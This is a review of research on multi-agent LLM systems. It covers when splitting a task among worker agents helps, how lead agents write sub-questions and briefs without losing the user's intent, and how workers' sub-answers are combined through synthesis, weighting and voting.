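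Yuan and colleagues prove that cutting a task at a bridge edge never increases the total amount of history that agents have to reread, provided that someone knows the whole graph beforehand. Suppose an agent takes ten steps, each of which adds 1,000 tokens to its history. At the second step it rereads 1,000 tokens, at the third 2,000, and so on:

- One agent: 0 + 1,000 + 2,000 + … + 9,000 = 45,000 tokens
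- Two agents with five steps each: 10,000 + 10,000 = 20,000 tokens
- Carrying one 1,000-token result through the second agent's five steps: 5,000 tokens

The split reduces rereading from 45,000 tokens to 25,000. The proof covers token use, not accuracy, and it doesn't cover a single agent that compresses its history, which would also save tokens.

In practice nobody knows the graph until the work is finished, so the agent has to predict it. In the SAIGE method, an agent estimates after each step which later steps will need the result. If it predicts a bridge edge, it starts a worker for the part on the other side and waits for that worker to finish. Workers can look up earlier results. Because the first agent waits, the design saves no time through parallelism, and any benefit must come from separate contexts and better-chosen cuts.

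Yuan and colleagues compared SAIGE with a single agent and with three earlier multi-agent systems, all running on OpenAI's Codex software. One of the earlier systems, DynTaskMAS, runs workers in parallel. The benchmarks were a newer version of Terminal-Bench, NL2Repo (writing a whole software library from one description), Deep Research Bench II (research reports) and AgentIF-OneDay (everyday tasks for an assistant). The table gives scores for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, followed by the number of tokens the agents read and wrote, in millions.

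| Benchmark | One agent | DynTaskMAS | SAIGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench 2.1 | 76.7 (475 / 8) | 68.3 (533 / 12) | 75.5 (501 / 10) |
| NL2Repo | 48.7 (1,408 / 10) | 44.2 (1,386 / 15) | 49.2 (1,282 / 11) |
| Deep Research Bench II | 51.5 (2,805 / 7) | 53.4 (3,240 / 21) | 55.2 (2,745 / 20) |
| AgentIF-OneDay | 53.6 (189 / 2) | 65.9 (233 / 4) | 71.8 (185 / 3) |

The parallel system did worse than one agent on both coding benchmarks and better on the other two. SAIGE roughly matched the single agent on coding and did best on research and everyday tasks. Results were similar with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, with SAIGE raising the score on everyday tasks from 62.3 to 74.4 and on research reports from 52.8 to 55.7.

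The everyday tasks are the best evidence so far that splitting can help without a larger budget, because SAIGE gained 18 points with DeepSeek-V4-Pro while using slightly fewer tokens in total. The research result is less clear. SAIGE again used slightly fewer total tokens than the single agent, but it wrote 20 million tokens while the single agent wrote 7 million. By Tran and Kiela's way of counting, the single agent probably had a much smaller budget, so SAIGE's gain of less than four points could well come from the extra writing.

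The score also depended heavily on the number of agents. With a limit of two agents, SAIGE scored 62.5 on the everyday tasks. The score rose to 71.8 with four agents and fell back to 64.0 with six, which used nearly twice as many tokens. Allowing workers to start their own workers lowered the four-agent score to 66.4. Yuan and colleagues chose four agents after pilot experiments, so their main results come from close to the method's best setting.

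They attribute the difference between benchmarks to the structure of the tasks. Everyday tasks averaged 2.8 bridge edges, which fits the good results with four agents, whereas steps in coding tasks tended to depend on much earlier results. The step-by-step illustration of this contrast uses only one run of each kind. Bridge edges were also hard to predict. On the everyday tasks, SAIGE's F1 score, which combines the share of predicted edges that were real with the share of real edges it found, was 0.66 out of 1.

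In one failure caused by a missed link, the agents had to make the game *Doom* run on a simulated computer that stores data in a particular layout. The plan didn't show that building the program depended on that layout. One agent kept changing settings that weren't causing the fault, while another kept testing the result and asking for a new version. Each was waiting for the other to solve the problem, but neither had the information to do so.

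Groups often got stuck like this on coding tasks. On research and everyday tasks, single agents more often stopped before finishing the work. Xia and colleagues reduced early stopping by shortening the context. Yuan and colleagues didn't compare SAIGE with a single agent that shortens its context, so some of SAIGE's advantage may be possible without workers.

### When the better design depends on the model

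Even a task that divides perfectly into parts can be easier to do whole. In *WybeCoder*, Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues (2026) asked models to write short programs and prove that the programs work. Lean, a system that checks proofs mechanically, accepted or rejected each attempt.

In their split design, software breaks the proof of a program into separate goals and assigns each to its own agent, with all the agents working in parallel. If an agent decides that its goal can't be proved, it can request a change to the program, and the system keeps any finished proofs that still apply. Once every goal has a proof, the system combines them and Lean checks the result again, so errors can't go unnoticed as they could in a research report.

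In the other design, one agent wrote the program and its proof together and revised them whenever Lean rejected an attempt. Up to 16 such agents worked on each problem independently, and the problem counted as solved if any of them succeeded. The table gives the share of problems solved on two benchmarks.

| Model | Verina, whole | Verina, split | Clever, whole | Clever, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
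| GPT-5 | 64.6% | 57.7% | 53.8% | 46.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55.6% | 57.7% | 32.8% | 34.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63.3% | 51.9% | 59.6% | 41.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.1% | 66.7% | 62.1% | 57.8% |

Splitting raised Gemini 3 Pro's score by one or two points and lowered the other three models' scores by between four and 19. The split had twice the nominal budget, with 128 agents allowed up to eight turns each (1,024 in total), while the 16 agents given the whole problem were allowed up to 32 each (512 in total). Too little computing is therefore unlikely to explain the losses.

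Gloeckle and colleagues don't establish why Gemini differs. An agent with the whole problem can rewrite the program as soon as a proof becomes awkward, and some models may be better at this than others. The comparison also gives repeated attempts an advantage they lack in ordinary research, because Lean can identify a correct proof with certainty and no tool can do that for 16 reports about where to live.

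The split system made better use of a large computing budget. For GPT-5 on Clever, more computing kept improving a single split attempt until about 1,200 model calls, after which starting a second attempt helped more. For the agent with the whole problem, a second attempt helped more after only 22 calls. The split system also used 357 workers to prove the correctness of Heapsort, a fairly complicated sorting program. People had first divided Heapsort into three parts by hand, because the models failed when given all of it at once.

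### Which questions repay splitting

The studies agree most that splitting works better when the parts of a task depend less on each other. Kim and colleagues' lead agent and all the earlier multi-agent systems that Yuan and colleagues tested did worse than a single agent on command-line tasks, even though the two teams used different software and models about a year apart. Both teams found gains when agents had to gather material on several fairly separate topics. Tran and Kiela's questions, which involve chains of facts, also fit this pattern.

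The proofs in WybeCoder show, though, that having separate parts isn't enough. Each part also has to need enough work to justify another agent. Workers that answer from memory, or that look up one fact each, use much of their budget on instructions and reports. A worker that has to read 50 company filings uses a far smaller share of its budget that way, and it keeps those filings out of the other agents' contexts.

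Questions that ask for a long list suit splitting well, because every worker's findings go into the answer. On WideSearch, using workers raised Kimi K2.5's score by 6.3 points, but Moonshot limited the agents' steps rather than their tokens, so extra reading could explain the gain. The evidence that splitting saves time is more convincing, so splitting a long list is usually the better choice when the budget is set in time rather than tokens.

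These features depend partly on the model. The single agents that scored 34.9% on financial analysis ran on models from 2025 or earlier, and a current model might do much better alone. The gain from splitting would then shrink, as it seems to on tasks that a single agent already handles well. But a more capable model may also plan the split better, so it isn't clear whether splitting will become more or less useful as models improve.

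With only three cities and two conditions to check, the family probably wouldn't gain enough accuracy from a group of agents to justify using one. The cities are nearly independent, but the relevant pages would easily fit in one current context window, and a single agent could more easily apply the same standard to every flat. Splitting would mainly save some time. If the family wanted to compare 60 cities, a single agent would have to discard or summarise much of what it had read before reaching the last one, so giving each agent a few cities would make much more sense.

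## How sub-questions are written, and where the user's intent is lost

To compare 60 cities, a lead agent might need fifteen workers, each with no information about the family beyond its brief. A worker can then answer its sub-question thoroughly and correctly and still return something the parent can't use. How often this happens depends on how the lead agent writes the sub-questions and how much of the original request it sends with them.

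### Splitting questions before there were workers

Researchers were splitting questions before they had agents to give the parts to. For *Break It Down* (2020), Wolfson and colleagues had crowd workers rewrite about 84,000 questions as numbered lists of small steps. In their notation, a question about the cheapest city with an English-language school would look roughly like this:

1. Return cities.
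2. Return #1 that have a school teaching in English.
3. Return the rent of a family flat in #2.
4. Return #2 where #3 is lowest.

Each number sign refers to the result of an earlier step, so the list is also a dependency graph. Wolfson and colleagues trained a model to write such lists and found that using them improved a system's answers to multi-hop questions. But the crowd workers only had to restate what a question already contained, while a lead agent also has to work out what the parent would want to know but didn't ask.

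Large language models could split a question after seeing a few examples in their prompt. Press and colleagues tested this in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* (2022) and found that a model with correct sub-answers still got about 40% of the overall questions wrong. This share, which they called the "compositionality gap", hardly shrank in larger versions of GPT-3, which improved faster at recalling single facts than at combining them.

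The self-ask method narrows the gap by having the model write a follow-up question, answer it, and repeat until it can answer the original. The follow-up questions are clearly marked, so a search engine can answer them instead of the model. On 125 two-step questions, GPT-3 got about 18% right when it answered directly, 46% when it reasoned in ordinary prose, 58% with self-ask, and 60% with self-ask and a search engine.

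In self-ask, the model writes each sub-question after answering the previous one. *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhou et al., 2022) instead has the model first break the question into a list of simpler problems. The model then solves them in order, seeing its earlier answers each time. On a test of translating commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions, this raised accuracy from 16% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning to over 99%. On school maths problems, the gain was less than two points. The examples in the prompt could demonstrate the few rules needed to split all the commands, but each maths problem needs its own plan.

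In both methods, the model still has the original question while it answers the parts. *Decomposed Prompting* (Khot et al., 2022) changed this by having a controlling prompt pass each sub-task to a separate handler. A handler can be another prompt, a search tool or an ordinary program, and it can split its task again. This worked better than the earlier methods on jobs such as reversing long lists. A handler can reverse half a list without knowing the purpose, but a worker looking for a school often needs to know what the family wants it for.

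### What a good sub-question must satisfy

Recent papers include the prompts their systems use to split questions, and these prompts are quite specific. *EMIR²* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers questions about long past conversations. It has one controller rather than parallel workers, but the controller must also decide whether and how to split a question.

Its prompt allows a split only if the answer requires finding and combining at least two separate facts. Comparisons, multi-hop questions and totals over many events qualify. A question doesn't qualify just because it is long or mentions several people, and the model should leave the question whole if it is unsure. When it splits a question, it writes two to four distinct, complementary sub-questions that preserve the original meaning, and marks which ones are essential to the answer.

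For questions that call for judgment, Liu and colleagues tell the model to look for different facts, constraints and competing explanations instead of rephrasing the expected conclusion. "Why would Porto suit this family best?" would break this rule, because a worker could answer it at length without finding anything against Porto.

*STEERSEARCH* (Thakur, Liao and colleagues, 2026) uses sub-questions to imitate a user who keeps redirecting a search. Its model writes a sequence of user messages rather than briefs for parallel workers, but many of the paper's requirements would still apply to briefs. The table combines some of these requirements with those of Liu and colleagues.

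| Requirement | What would break it in the family's case |
|---|---|
| Keep the original meaning | "What are the best schools in Lyon?" |
| Have a clear target | "Lyon family life" |
| Look for something new | Two workers both researching rents in Lyon |
| Stay within the question | "What is the average salary in Lyon?" |
| Lead to the kind of answer the user wants | Three city reports and no comparison |

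Thakur and colleagues could enforce their rules unusually well. The model that wrote the sub-questions had the right answer, so it could check that the last sub-question led to it. Three instances of GPT-5.4 then judged each sequence, and any one of them could reject it. A lead agent doesn't have the answer, so it can only compare its sub-questions with the request.

### What goes into a brief

A brief has to turn a sub-question into a job that a worker can do alone. Anthropic at first let its lead agent write short briefs such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One worker then investigated the 2021 shortage of car chips, while two others investigated 2025 supply chains. The brief didn't specify a period or divide the work, so the workers chose their own periods and two of them did the same research.

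Each of the four parts that Anthropic now recommends prevents a different mistake. A clear objective would have specified which shortage the user meant, and boundaries would have kept the two workers from duplicating each other's work. An agreed output format makes reports easier to compare. Guidance on tools helps keep a worker from searching where the answer doesn't exist, as in Anthropic's example of an agent that searches the web for something found only in a company's Slack messages.

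Suppose the parent also wants to live within walking distance of the school. A fuller brief for the Lyon worker might then read:

> A family is choosing between Porto, Valencia and Lyon for a move next August. Other workers are covering Porto and Valencia. Find schools in Lyon that teach in English and have a place for that August. Then find family flats within walking distance of each one, for at most 1,500 euros a month. We do not know the daughter's age, the size of the family, or whether the rent limit includes heating. Do not guess these details, but explain how the answer depends on them. Use the schools' own admissions pages and current listings. For each school, give the ages it takes, its fees, how many of its lessons are in English, and the rents nearby with and without heating. Include links. Mention anything else that could change the family's decision.

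The Valencia brief at the start included an invented family of three, and the worker had no way to tell it was invented. Here, the lead agent separates what the parent said from what nobody knows. It also allows the worker to report things it wasn't asked to find, which matters if the lead agent has forgotten something.

More detailed instructions aren't always better. Cognition's manager agents wrote overly detailed instructions about code they hardly knew, and a lead agent knows just as little about Lyon before anyone has searched. Anthropic prefers general search advice to rigid rules. A sensible compromise is to specify exactly what the family wants and let the worker decide how to find it.

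Even a careful plan may prove wrong once evidence comes in. Liu and colleagues deal with this partly by searching first, so the controller has seen some evidence when it writes its sub-questions. After each round of searching, the controller checks the evidence against the original question and every sub-question, then writes the next search to fill any gap. It stops when the evidence supports an answer to the original question and all its required parts, or after a set number of rounds (eight by default).

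Checking the original question separately matters because answering the sub-questions may not answer it. When Liu and colleagues allowed only one search, accuracy fell, most of all on multi-hop questions. More rounds helped up to a point, after which they mainly used more tokens. Each revision wastes more work when workers run in parallel, since a lead agent that waits for all of them may discover a bad brief only after a whole round of research.

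### How much of the request each worker sees

The lead agent can send a worker only its sub-question, add the user's original question, or pass on the whole conversation.

| What the worker receives | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-question only | A short context and an independent view | It can't tell when the brief misstates the request |
| Original question too | It can notice a condition that the brief left out | It may try to answer the whole question |
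| Full conversation too | It may learn why the user is asking | It may follow wishes that the user has since dropped |

Sending a 50-token question to fifteen workers adds 750 tokens, while sending them a 20,000-token conversation adds 300,000 before any research begins. Anthropic considers tasks in which every agent needs the same context a poor fit for multiple agents, and this repeated reading is one reason.

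Independence helps most when a worker is checking something. Cognition's code reviewers did best without the coder's context, because they had to question the coder's assumptions. But a worker judging whether a school is suitable needs to know what the family would consider suitable. The lead agent can often give the worker both independence and context by passing on the parent's wishes but not its own impression that Porto looks cheapest.

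### Five ways to lose what the family wanted

The simplest way to lose the user's intent is to drop a constraint. Suppose the lead agent asks the Porto worker for "English-language schools and family flats under 1,500 euros" but doesn't mention that the family needs them in August. The worker might accurately report a school with a two-year waiting list and a flat that is free only until June, neither of which the family can use.

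A broken dependency is harder to see, because each brief can look complete. Suppose the lead agent splits the question by topic, giving rent to one worker and schools to another. Family flats in Lyon typically cost 1,300 euros a month, but those within walking distance of the only suitable school cost 1,800, which the family can't afford. The rent worker reports 1,300 and the school worker reports that the school has a place, so the lead agent wrongly concludes that Lyon meets both conditions.

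The information that the rent worker needed was the location of the school, which another worker was still looking for. Splitting by city puts both steps in the same context:

- Split by topic: the school worker would have to send locations to the rent worker for Porto, Valencia and Lyon, so three links run between workers.
- Split by city: each worker finds a school and then searches for flats near it, so no link runs between workers.

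The three city workers can still run at the same time, but splitting by city also makes them more likely to interpret the user's words differently. The parent wants a school that "teaches in English". The Porto worker might count only schools that teach every lesson in English, while the Valencia worker accepts bilingual schools. Valencia would then appear to have more choice because its worker used a looser definition. As with rents, a single worker for all three cities would probably have applied one standard. The lead agent can prevent this by putting one definition in every brief, or by asking for the share of lessons taught in English, as in the Lyon brief.

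Sometimes the lead agent passes on every condition but not the purpose behind them. Suppose the parent said earlier in the conversation that the daughter will return to a British school in two years. The Lyon worker recommends a school that teaches an American curriculum in English, which satisfies the brief but may make her return harder. Comparing the brief with the parent's final question wouldn't reveal the problem, because the question doesn't state the purpose either.

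Finally, the lead agent may leave some aspect of the question unassigned. Many English-language schools abroad are private and charge fees. If one worker looks for schools with places and another looks for flats within the rent limit, neither has been told to check school fees, and the family could end up with a flat next to a school it can't afford. Splitting the question by city doesn't prevent this, since the lead agent can just as easily leave fees out of all three city briefs.

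### Evidence from systems with several agents

Anthropic's semiconductor case shows that some of these failures happen, but not how often. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied failed runs more broadly in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* People first read records of runs and sorted the failures into 14 types, then a language model labeled more than 1,600 records from seven systems. About 44% of the failures came from how developers had specified or designed the system, 32% from misalignment between agents, and 24% from poor checking of the result. These shares are rough estimates, since they changed by several percentage points between versions of the paper.

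Four of the failure types, which together make up roughly a quarter of the failures, come closest to losing the user's intent. Agents disobeyed the requirements of the task (about 12% of failures), drifted away from the task (7%), didn't ask for clarification when they needed it (7%) or withheld information from another agent (1%).

That quarter is a share of failures, not of tasks, and a run can contain several failures. Many of the systems also gave agents fixed roles, such as programmer and tester, to write software instead of dividing a research question. A single agent can disobey a requirement too, so without single agents for comparison, the shares don't show how much of the problem splitting causes.

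Tran and Kiela's finding that their groups drifted from the question is closer to decomposition, but every worker in that study had the original question. Thakur and colleagues' data allow a more direct comparison. They tested small models on multi-hop questions in their original form and on sub-questions that replaced the original. The table averages the exact-match scores over the same four question sets.

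| Model and training | Original question | All sub-questions at once | Sub-questions one by one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, whole questions only | 33.9% | 16.5% | 11.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, with interruptions | 36.1% | 30.6% | 31.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, whole questions only | 41.5% | 34.3% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, with interruptions | 42.3% | 38.7% | 44.6% |

The weakest model lost half its score or more when it received all the parts of the question instead of the question itself. The loss was much smaller for Qwen3-4B, and training on interrupted searches eliminated it when the parts arrived one by one. So the sub-questions usually contained enough information to reach the answer, and much of the loss came from models failing to use them properly.

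Some sub-questions were poor, despite the three judges. In one sequence, the first is about the location of Teide National Park, the second is about the location of Garajonay National Park, and the third is about national parks in Spain's Atlantic islands. The correct answer is "Canary Islands, Spain", but none of the three is about what the two parks have in common. Thakur and colleagues count this as a failure to combine facts, but it could equally be a failure to convey the original question in the sub-questions.

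In all these runs, a single agent received the sub-questions, so the comparison doesn't measure any losses between workers. None of these studies ran a direct test, which would give parallel workers the same briefs with and without the user's original words, then count how many of the user's conditions the final answer met.

### Evidence from conversations

Researchers have done much more work on users who are unclear or change their minds while talking to a single model. These experiments don't test decomposition, but they matter here because the lead agent has to understand the conversation before it can write a good brief.

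In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Laban and colleagues divided complete instructions into pieces and revealed them over several messages. Performance fell by an average of 39% across six kinds of task. When the models received all the pieces in one message, they kept about 95% of their original performance. Breaking up the text therefore did little harm as long as one model could read all the pieces before it started work.

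*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) tested models in conversations where the user revises a detail or switches to a related task. Each conversation ended with the same request as an existing test question, so the original scoring could be reused. After six changes, GPT 5.5's accuracy on school maths fell from 99.0% to 80.5%. It scored 97.0% after two revised details and 87.5% after two task switches. On web research, GPT 5.5's score fell from 65% to 57%, and DeepSeek V3.2's fell from 36% to 15%.

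Reminding the model what the user currently wants helped but didn't fully restore its performance. On database questions with task switches, GPT 5.5 scored 65% without help, 75% when each message included a correct summary of the current request, and 80% when it received only the final request. Tack and colleagues therefore distinguish between misunderstanding what the user wants and understanding it but still acting on something older.

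Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied the second problem more closely in *When Users Change Their Minds*, using a test called IntentFlux. A simulated user replaces values it gave earlier or withdraws conditions it had added. In the family's case, the rent limit might rise from 1,300 to 1,500 euros, or the parent might ask for a garden and later drop the request. In the hardest version, the eight models each solved 18% to 26% of tasks completely, down from 58% to 64%.

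The hardest conversations averaged 37 turns in a calibration run, but length alone doesn't explain the drop in scores. In a control experiment, the user stated the final request at the start and then only confirmed that nothing had changed. The average score was 0.734, compared with 0.778 for a single message and 0.469 for an equally long conversation in which the request changed.

The same study tested a remedy called StateForge. Before the model answers, a tracker works out which requirements still apply and removes outdated ones, along with any conclusions that relied on them. This raised the average score from 0.367 to 0.467. Replacing the tracker's list with the correct one raised it to 0.549, still below the 0.778 that the model achieved with the final request alone. Ordinary methods of compressing the conversation scored 0.354 and 0.392, so shortening the history did little to remove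 the outdated requirements.

The gap between 0.549 and 0.778 suggests that workers with fresh contexts have an unexpected advantage. The model had the correct requirements in both cases, but in the lower-scoring one it could still read the old conversation. A worker that receives only a correct brief is closer to the higher-scoring case. Sending every worker the full history, as Yan recommended in 2025, would remove this advantage whenever the user has changed their mind. But the lead agent still has to read the whole conversation, and if it writes an outdated requirement into the brief, the worker has no way to notice.

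### Asking the user

When the lead agent doesn't know something, it can ask the user. Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Oracle Communication* with simulated users who leave things out, express themselves badly or hold mistaken beliefs. These users can also change their minds without saying so. Each question uses up some of their limited patience, and when it runs out, the agent has to act on what it knows. The table gives success rates for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

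| Method | Online shopping | Retail service | Airline service |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 52.5% | 49.9% | 46.6% |
| Plain questions | 54.8% | 67.6% | 55.3% |
| Best of ten methods | 58.0% | 71.6% | 59.5% |
| Belief Graph | 45.6% | 62.3% | 51.1% |

Asking the user questions helped far more in retail service, where the agent changes real orders, than in online shopping, where one method (Belief Graph) did worse than asking nothing. The quality of the questions may be part of the reason. With the plain method, only 36% of questions in online shopping concerned something the user had left unresolved, compared with 59% in retail service. The other questions used up the user's patience without getting the agent the information it needed.

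The system should ask the family how old their daughter is, because her age can rule out a school, but it probably shouldn't interrupt them to ask whether they prefer a balcony. If the system splits the work, it should ask questions like the one about age before it writes the briefs, since one answer can then correct all of them. If a worker discovers a school's age limit halfway through, its question has to go through the lead agent to the parent, and the answer has to come back the same way.

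Misunderstandings of this kind also occur outside simulations. The same team examined 16,596 sessions on a commercial agent platform. Among the sessions on which two judges strictly agreed, 23.7% had a mismatch between request and intent. The mismatched sessions needed more tool calls and received lower scores, but the mismatch may not have caused these differences, because harder tasks may also be harder to describe clearly.

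### Showing the plan and sharing the question

A user can also correct a misunderstanding that the agent hasn't detected. Google's Deep Research shows the user a research plan to edit or approve before it starts searching. A parent who saw "find schools, find flats, compare" might well add fees, or point out that August was missing.

Plan review is less good at catching ambiguities. "Find schools that teach in English" looks right to a parent however the workers will interpret it. The plan would have to state its definitions and assumptions to show which meaning they will use, and a parent may not read a page of those carefully. No controlled comparison seems to show how much plan review improves the final reports, so the case for it is that a correction takes little work before the research begins and much more afterwards.

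Reading the plan may also change what the parent wants. For example, they might reconsider the rent limit because of fees. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, an agent's question could prompt the user to change a requirement, and the user didn't always fully state the change. A lead agent should therefore reread the whole request after a correction, instead of changing only the line the parent edited.

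Sending the original question to every worker takes even less work and requires nothing from the user. It would tell the Porto worker about August, which its brief left out, but not about the British school or the fees. Tran and Kiela sent the original question to all their workers, so we can't tell from their study how much it helped, but it didn't prevent all drift.

A worker may also answer the wrong question. Thakur and colleagues found that models trained on single questions often kept answering an earlier question after the user had asked a new one, which they call "answer-target anchoring". In one of their examples, the user first asks which team Louis Dunbar played for (the Harlem Globetrotters), then how many countries the team has played in. An anchored model may look up the countries and still answer with the team's name. A worker given both the parent's question and a sub-question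 might make a similar mistake, so the brief should make clear which is the task and which is background.

### Changing course during a run

The parent may remember that the daughter is nine only after the research has started. Thakur and colleagues trained models for such interruptions by inserting new user messages at random points in a search. If a model had already answered the earlier question, the training software removed that answer but kept the search results. The training nearly tripled Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on questions that arrived one by one and raised Qwen3-4B's by eight points (last column of the earlier table).

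An extra reward for reasoning about the latest request raised the scores further, to 39.6% and 45.1%. The training also helped on conversations written by people, where a GPT-5.5 judge accepted 30.2% of Qwen3-4B's answers, up from 6.4%. Most answers were still wrong, but these were very small models, and larger ones needed the training less. At 14 billion parameters, the model trained only on whole questions scored 35.0%, and the model trained on interruptions scored about 43.6%.

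In a split system, the correction also has to reach the right workers. The daughter's age affects every search for a school, while a new rent limit affects only the search for flats. In 2025, Anthropic's lead agent couldn't redirect a running worker, so it would have had to wait for the round to finish before sending new briefs. A system that can interrupt a worker can either correct it, which keeps its findings but risks leaving it anchored to its earlier work, or replace it with a fresh one. If the Lyon worker has spent an hour on a secondary school, it may be better to start a fresh worker with the daughter's age in its brief, as long as the lead agent passes on any findings that still apply.

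## How sub-answers are combined, and whether errors are corrected or compounded

Even when every brief is accurate, the sub-answers may conflict, leave gaps or be uncertain. One worker might find that a school in Lyon takes nine-year-olds, another might find that it doesn't, and a third might find nothing. The family still needs an answer, and the lead agent may correct a mistake or carry it into the recommendation, depending on how it combines the reports.

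### Ways to combine sub-answers

The simplest method needs no model. Each worker returns rows in an agreed format, and software merges the rows that share a key, such as the name of a school. This works only if the keys match. If one worker gives a school's French name and another gives its English name, the software lists the school twice, each time with only part of its information.

More often, a model reads the sub-answers and writes a synthesis. *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (2026) describes an aggregator agent that removes repetition, discards weak evidence, and either settles conflicts or points them out. It also keeps an identifier for each source so that a later agent can trace every claim in the final report. The sub-answers have to fit in one context, and the model has to judge how to handle conflicts.

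Voting among workers given the same sub-question works only if their answers match exactly or a model can decide which ones mean the same thing. It works better for "Does this school take nine-year-olds?" than for "What does a family flat cost?", because three careful workers might answer the second question with 1,280, 1,310 and 1,350 euros.

Weighting gives some answers more influence than others. Shi and colleagues describe systems that score a leading scientific journal above an unverified blog. In the family's case, a school's own admissions page should probably outweigh a relocation company's list. Weights can also be based on the workers' confidence, if it is accurate.

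Finally, the lead agent can send follow-ups. *MuninAI* (2026), a research system, marks each sub-question as open, resolved or unresolvable. The last label distinguishes facts that no website gives, which may need a phone call, from questions that no worker has researched, which need a new search. Follow-ups take extra rounds, though, and the lead agent can only send one if it notices a problem.

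| Method | Conflicting answers | Missing answer | Uncertain answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging rows | Keeps both, or picks one by a fixed rule | Leaves a blank or drops the row | Loses the doubt unless the table has a column for it |
| Written synthesis | May explain the conflict or silently pick a side | May mention the gap or write around it | May keep the doubt or leave it out |
| Voting | Takes the most common answer | Counts the remaining votes | Counts a guess as a full vote |
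| Weighting | Favours the more trusted answer | Uses only the remaining answers | Gives it less influence |
| Follow-ups | Sends a worker to find the reason | Sends out a new brief | Looks for better evidence |

Averaging conflicting numbers can hide what the family needs to know. If one site lists rents in Porto at 1,200 euros and another at 1,600, the average is within the family's limit. But the first site may be listing unfurnished flats and the second furnished ones, in which case the family can afford only an unfurnished flat. MuninAI's design requires the synthesis to show such disagreements instead of averaging them.

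### How errors add up

Suppose an answer requires five sub-answers, each of which is right 90% of the time, and the workers' mistakes are independent. The chance that all five are right is:

- Without a check: 0.9⁵ ≈ 59%
- With a check that repairs half the errors: 0.95⁵ ≈ 77%

With ten sub-answers, the chances fall to 35% and 60%. The lead agent can also make mistakes. If it combines correct sub-answers properly 90% of the time, the 77% chance falls to 70%.

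A check can also introduce errors. In every 100 sub-answers, ten are wrong and this check corrects five of them. If it also made one in 18 of the 90 correct sub-answers wrong, it would add five errors, and the total would still be ten.

For many questions, a single error does less damage. In a list of 60 cities, one wrong rent makes one row wrong. In the family's case, a mistake about rents in Lyon affects the choice only if it changes Lyon's rank among the cities or puts Lyon on the wrong side of the 1,500-euro limit.

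The 59% figure assumes that workers make mistakes independently. If one cause, such as a badly written brief, always made all five workers wrong together, the chance that all five are right would be 90%. Shared mistakes therefore do less damage than independent ones when a question needs every part to be right, but much more damage to voting, which relies on workers making different mistakes. These figures count wrong answers, whereas the 17.2-fold and 4.4-fold error amplification in Kim, Gu and colleagues' study of group designs measured extra work.

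### Voting until one answer leads

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used voting to correct errors at every step of a long task. Agents keep answering the same sub-question until one answer has k more votes than any other. If each agent is right with probability p, and all the wrong agents give the same wrong answer, the right answer wins with probability:

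P = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)

To see why, take p = 0.9 and k = 3, and suppose the right answer wins a sequence of votes by four to one. If we swap the right and wrong votes, the wrong answer wins by four to one. The original sequence is (0.9 / 0.1)³ = 729 times as likely as the swapped one, because it has three more right votes and three fewer wrong ones. The same ratio holds between every sequence the right answer wins and its swapped version, so the right answer wins 729 times out of 730, or about 99.9% of the time.

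All five sub-answers would then be right about 99.3% of the time, compared with 59% without voting. This requires an average of 3.7 votes per sub-question. The table shows how the results change when the agents are less accurate.

| Chance that one agent is right | Chance that the vote is right (k = 3) | Average number of votes |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.9% | 3.7 |
| 70% | 92.7% | 6.4 |
| 60% | 77.1% | 8.1 |
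| 40% | 22.9% | 8.1 |

Voting makes the result worse if agents are usually wrong and agree on the same mistake. If their wrong answers differ, each wrong answer gets fewer votes, so the right answer is more likely to win than the formula implies.

Splitting a task into small steps greatly reduces the work that voting takes, because two agents often agree on one step but rarely give identical answers to a long series of steps. With p = 0.9 and the same k, Meyerson and colleagues' cost formula gives about 1.5 times as much work for voting on five-step answers as for voting on every step, and about 175 times as much for 50-step answers. This is one of the stronger arguments for very fine decomposition, at least where agents can vote on each step.

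The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. An agent that made one mistake in every 1,000 moves would have practically no chance of finishing without an error. Requiring a lead of two votes at each move would raise the chance to about 35%, and a lead of three would raise it to 99.9%. With a required lead of three, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, a fairly small model, made every move correctly.

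The system also discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. About one in 1,000 short answers was wrong, compared with about one in ten answers longer than roughly 700 tokens. Discarding malformed answers instead of repairing them reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. Some of these shared mistakes remained, and one move took 18 rounds of voting for no obvious reason.

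The puzzle suits this method unusually well:

- Every prompt included a strategy for solving the whole puzzle, so no agent had to work out how to split it.
- With this strategy, each move has one right answer in a fixed format, so software can count the votes.
- The moves are about equally hard.
- Meyerson and colleagues knew the right answers, so they could measure the error rate in advance and choose k accordingly.

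Research questions have few of these properties. A lead agent can't look up how often its workers are wrong about schools in Lyon, and the worst errors may come from the split itself. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that they tested agents' ability to carry out a plan rather than devise one. In an early experiment, they also let agents propose and vote on ways to split a problem. They report promising results on multiplying large numbers, a task where a good split is still quite easy to describe.

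### When workers make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. Among 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Among 349 models on another set of questions, the figures were 42% and 13%.

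Models from the same company tended to share more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Better workers should make fewer mistakes, but the mistakes that remain may be harder to outvote.

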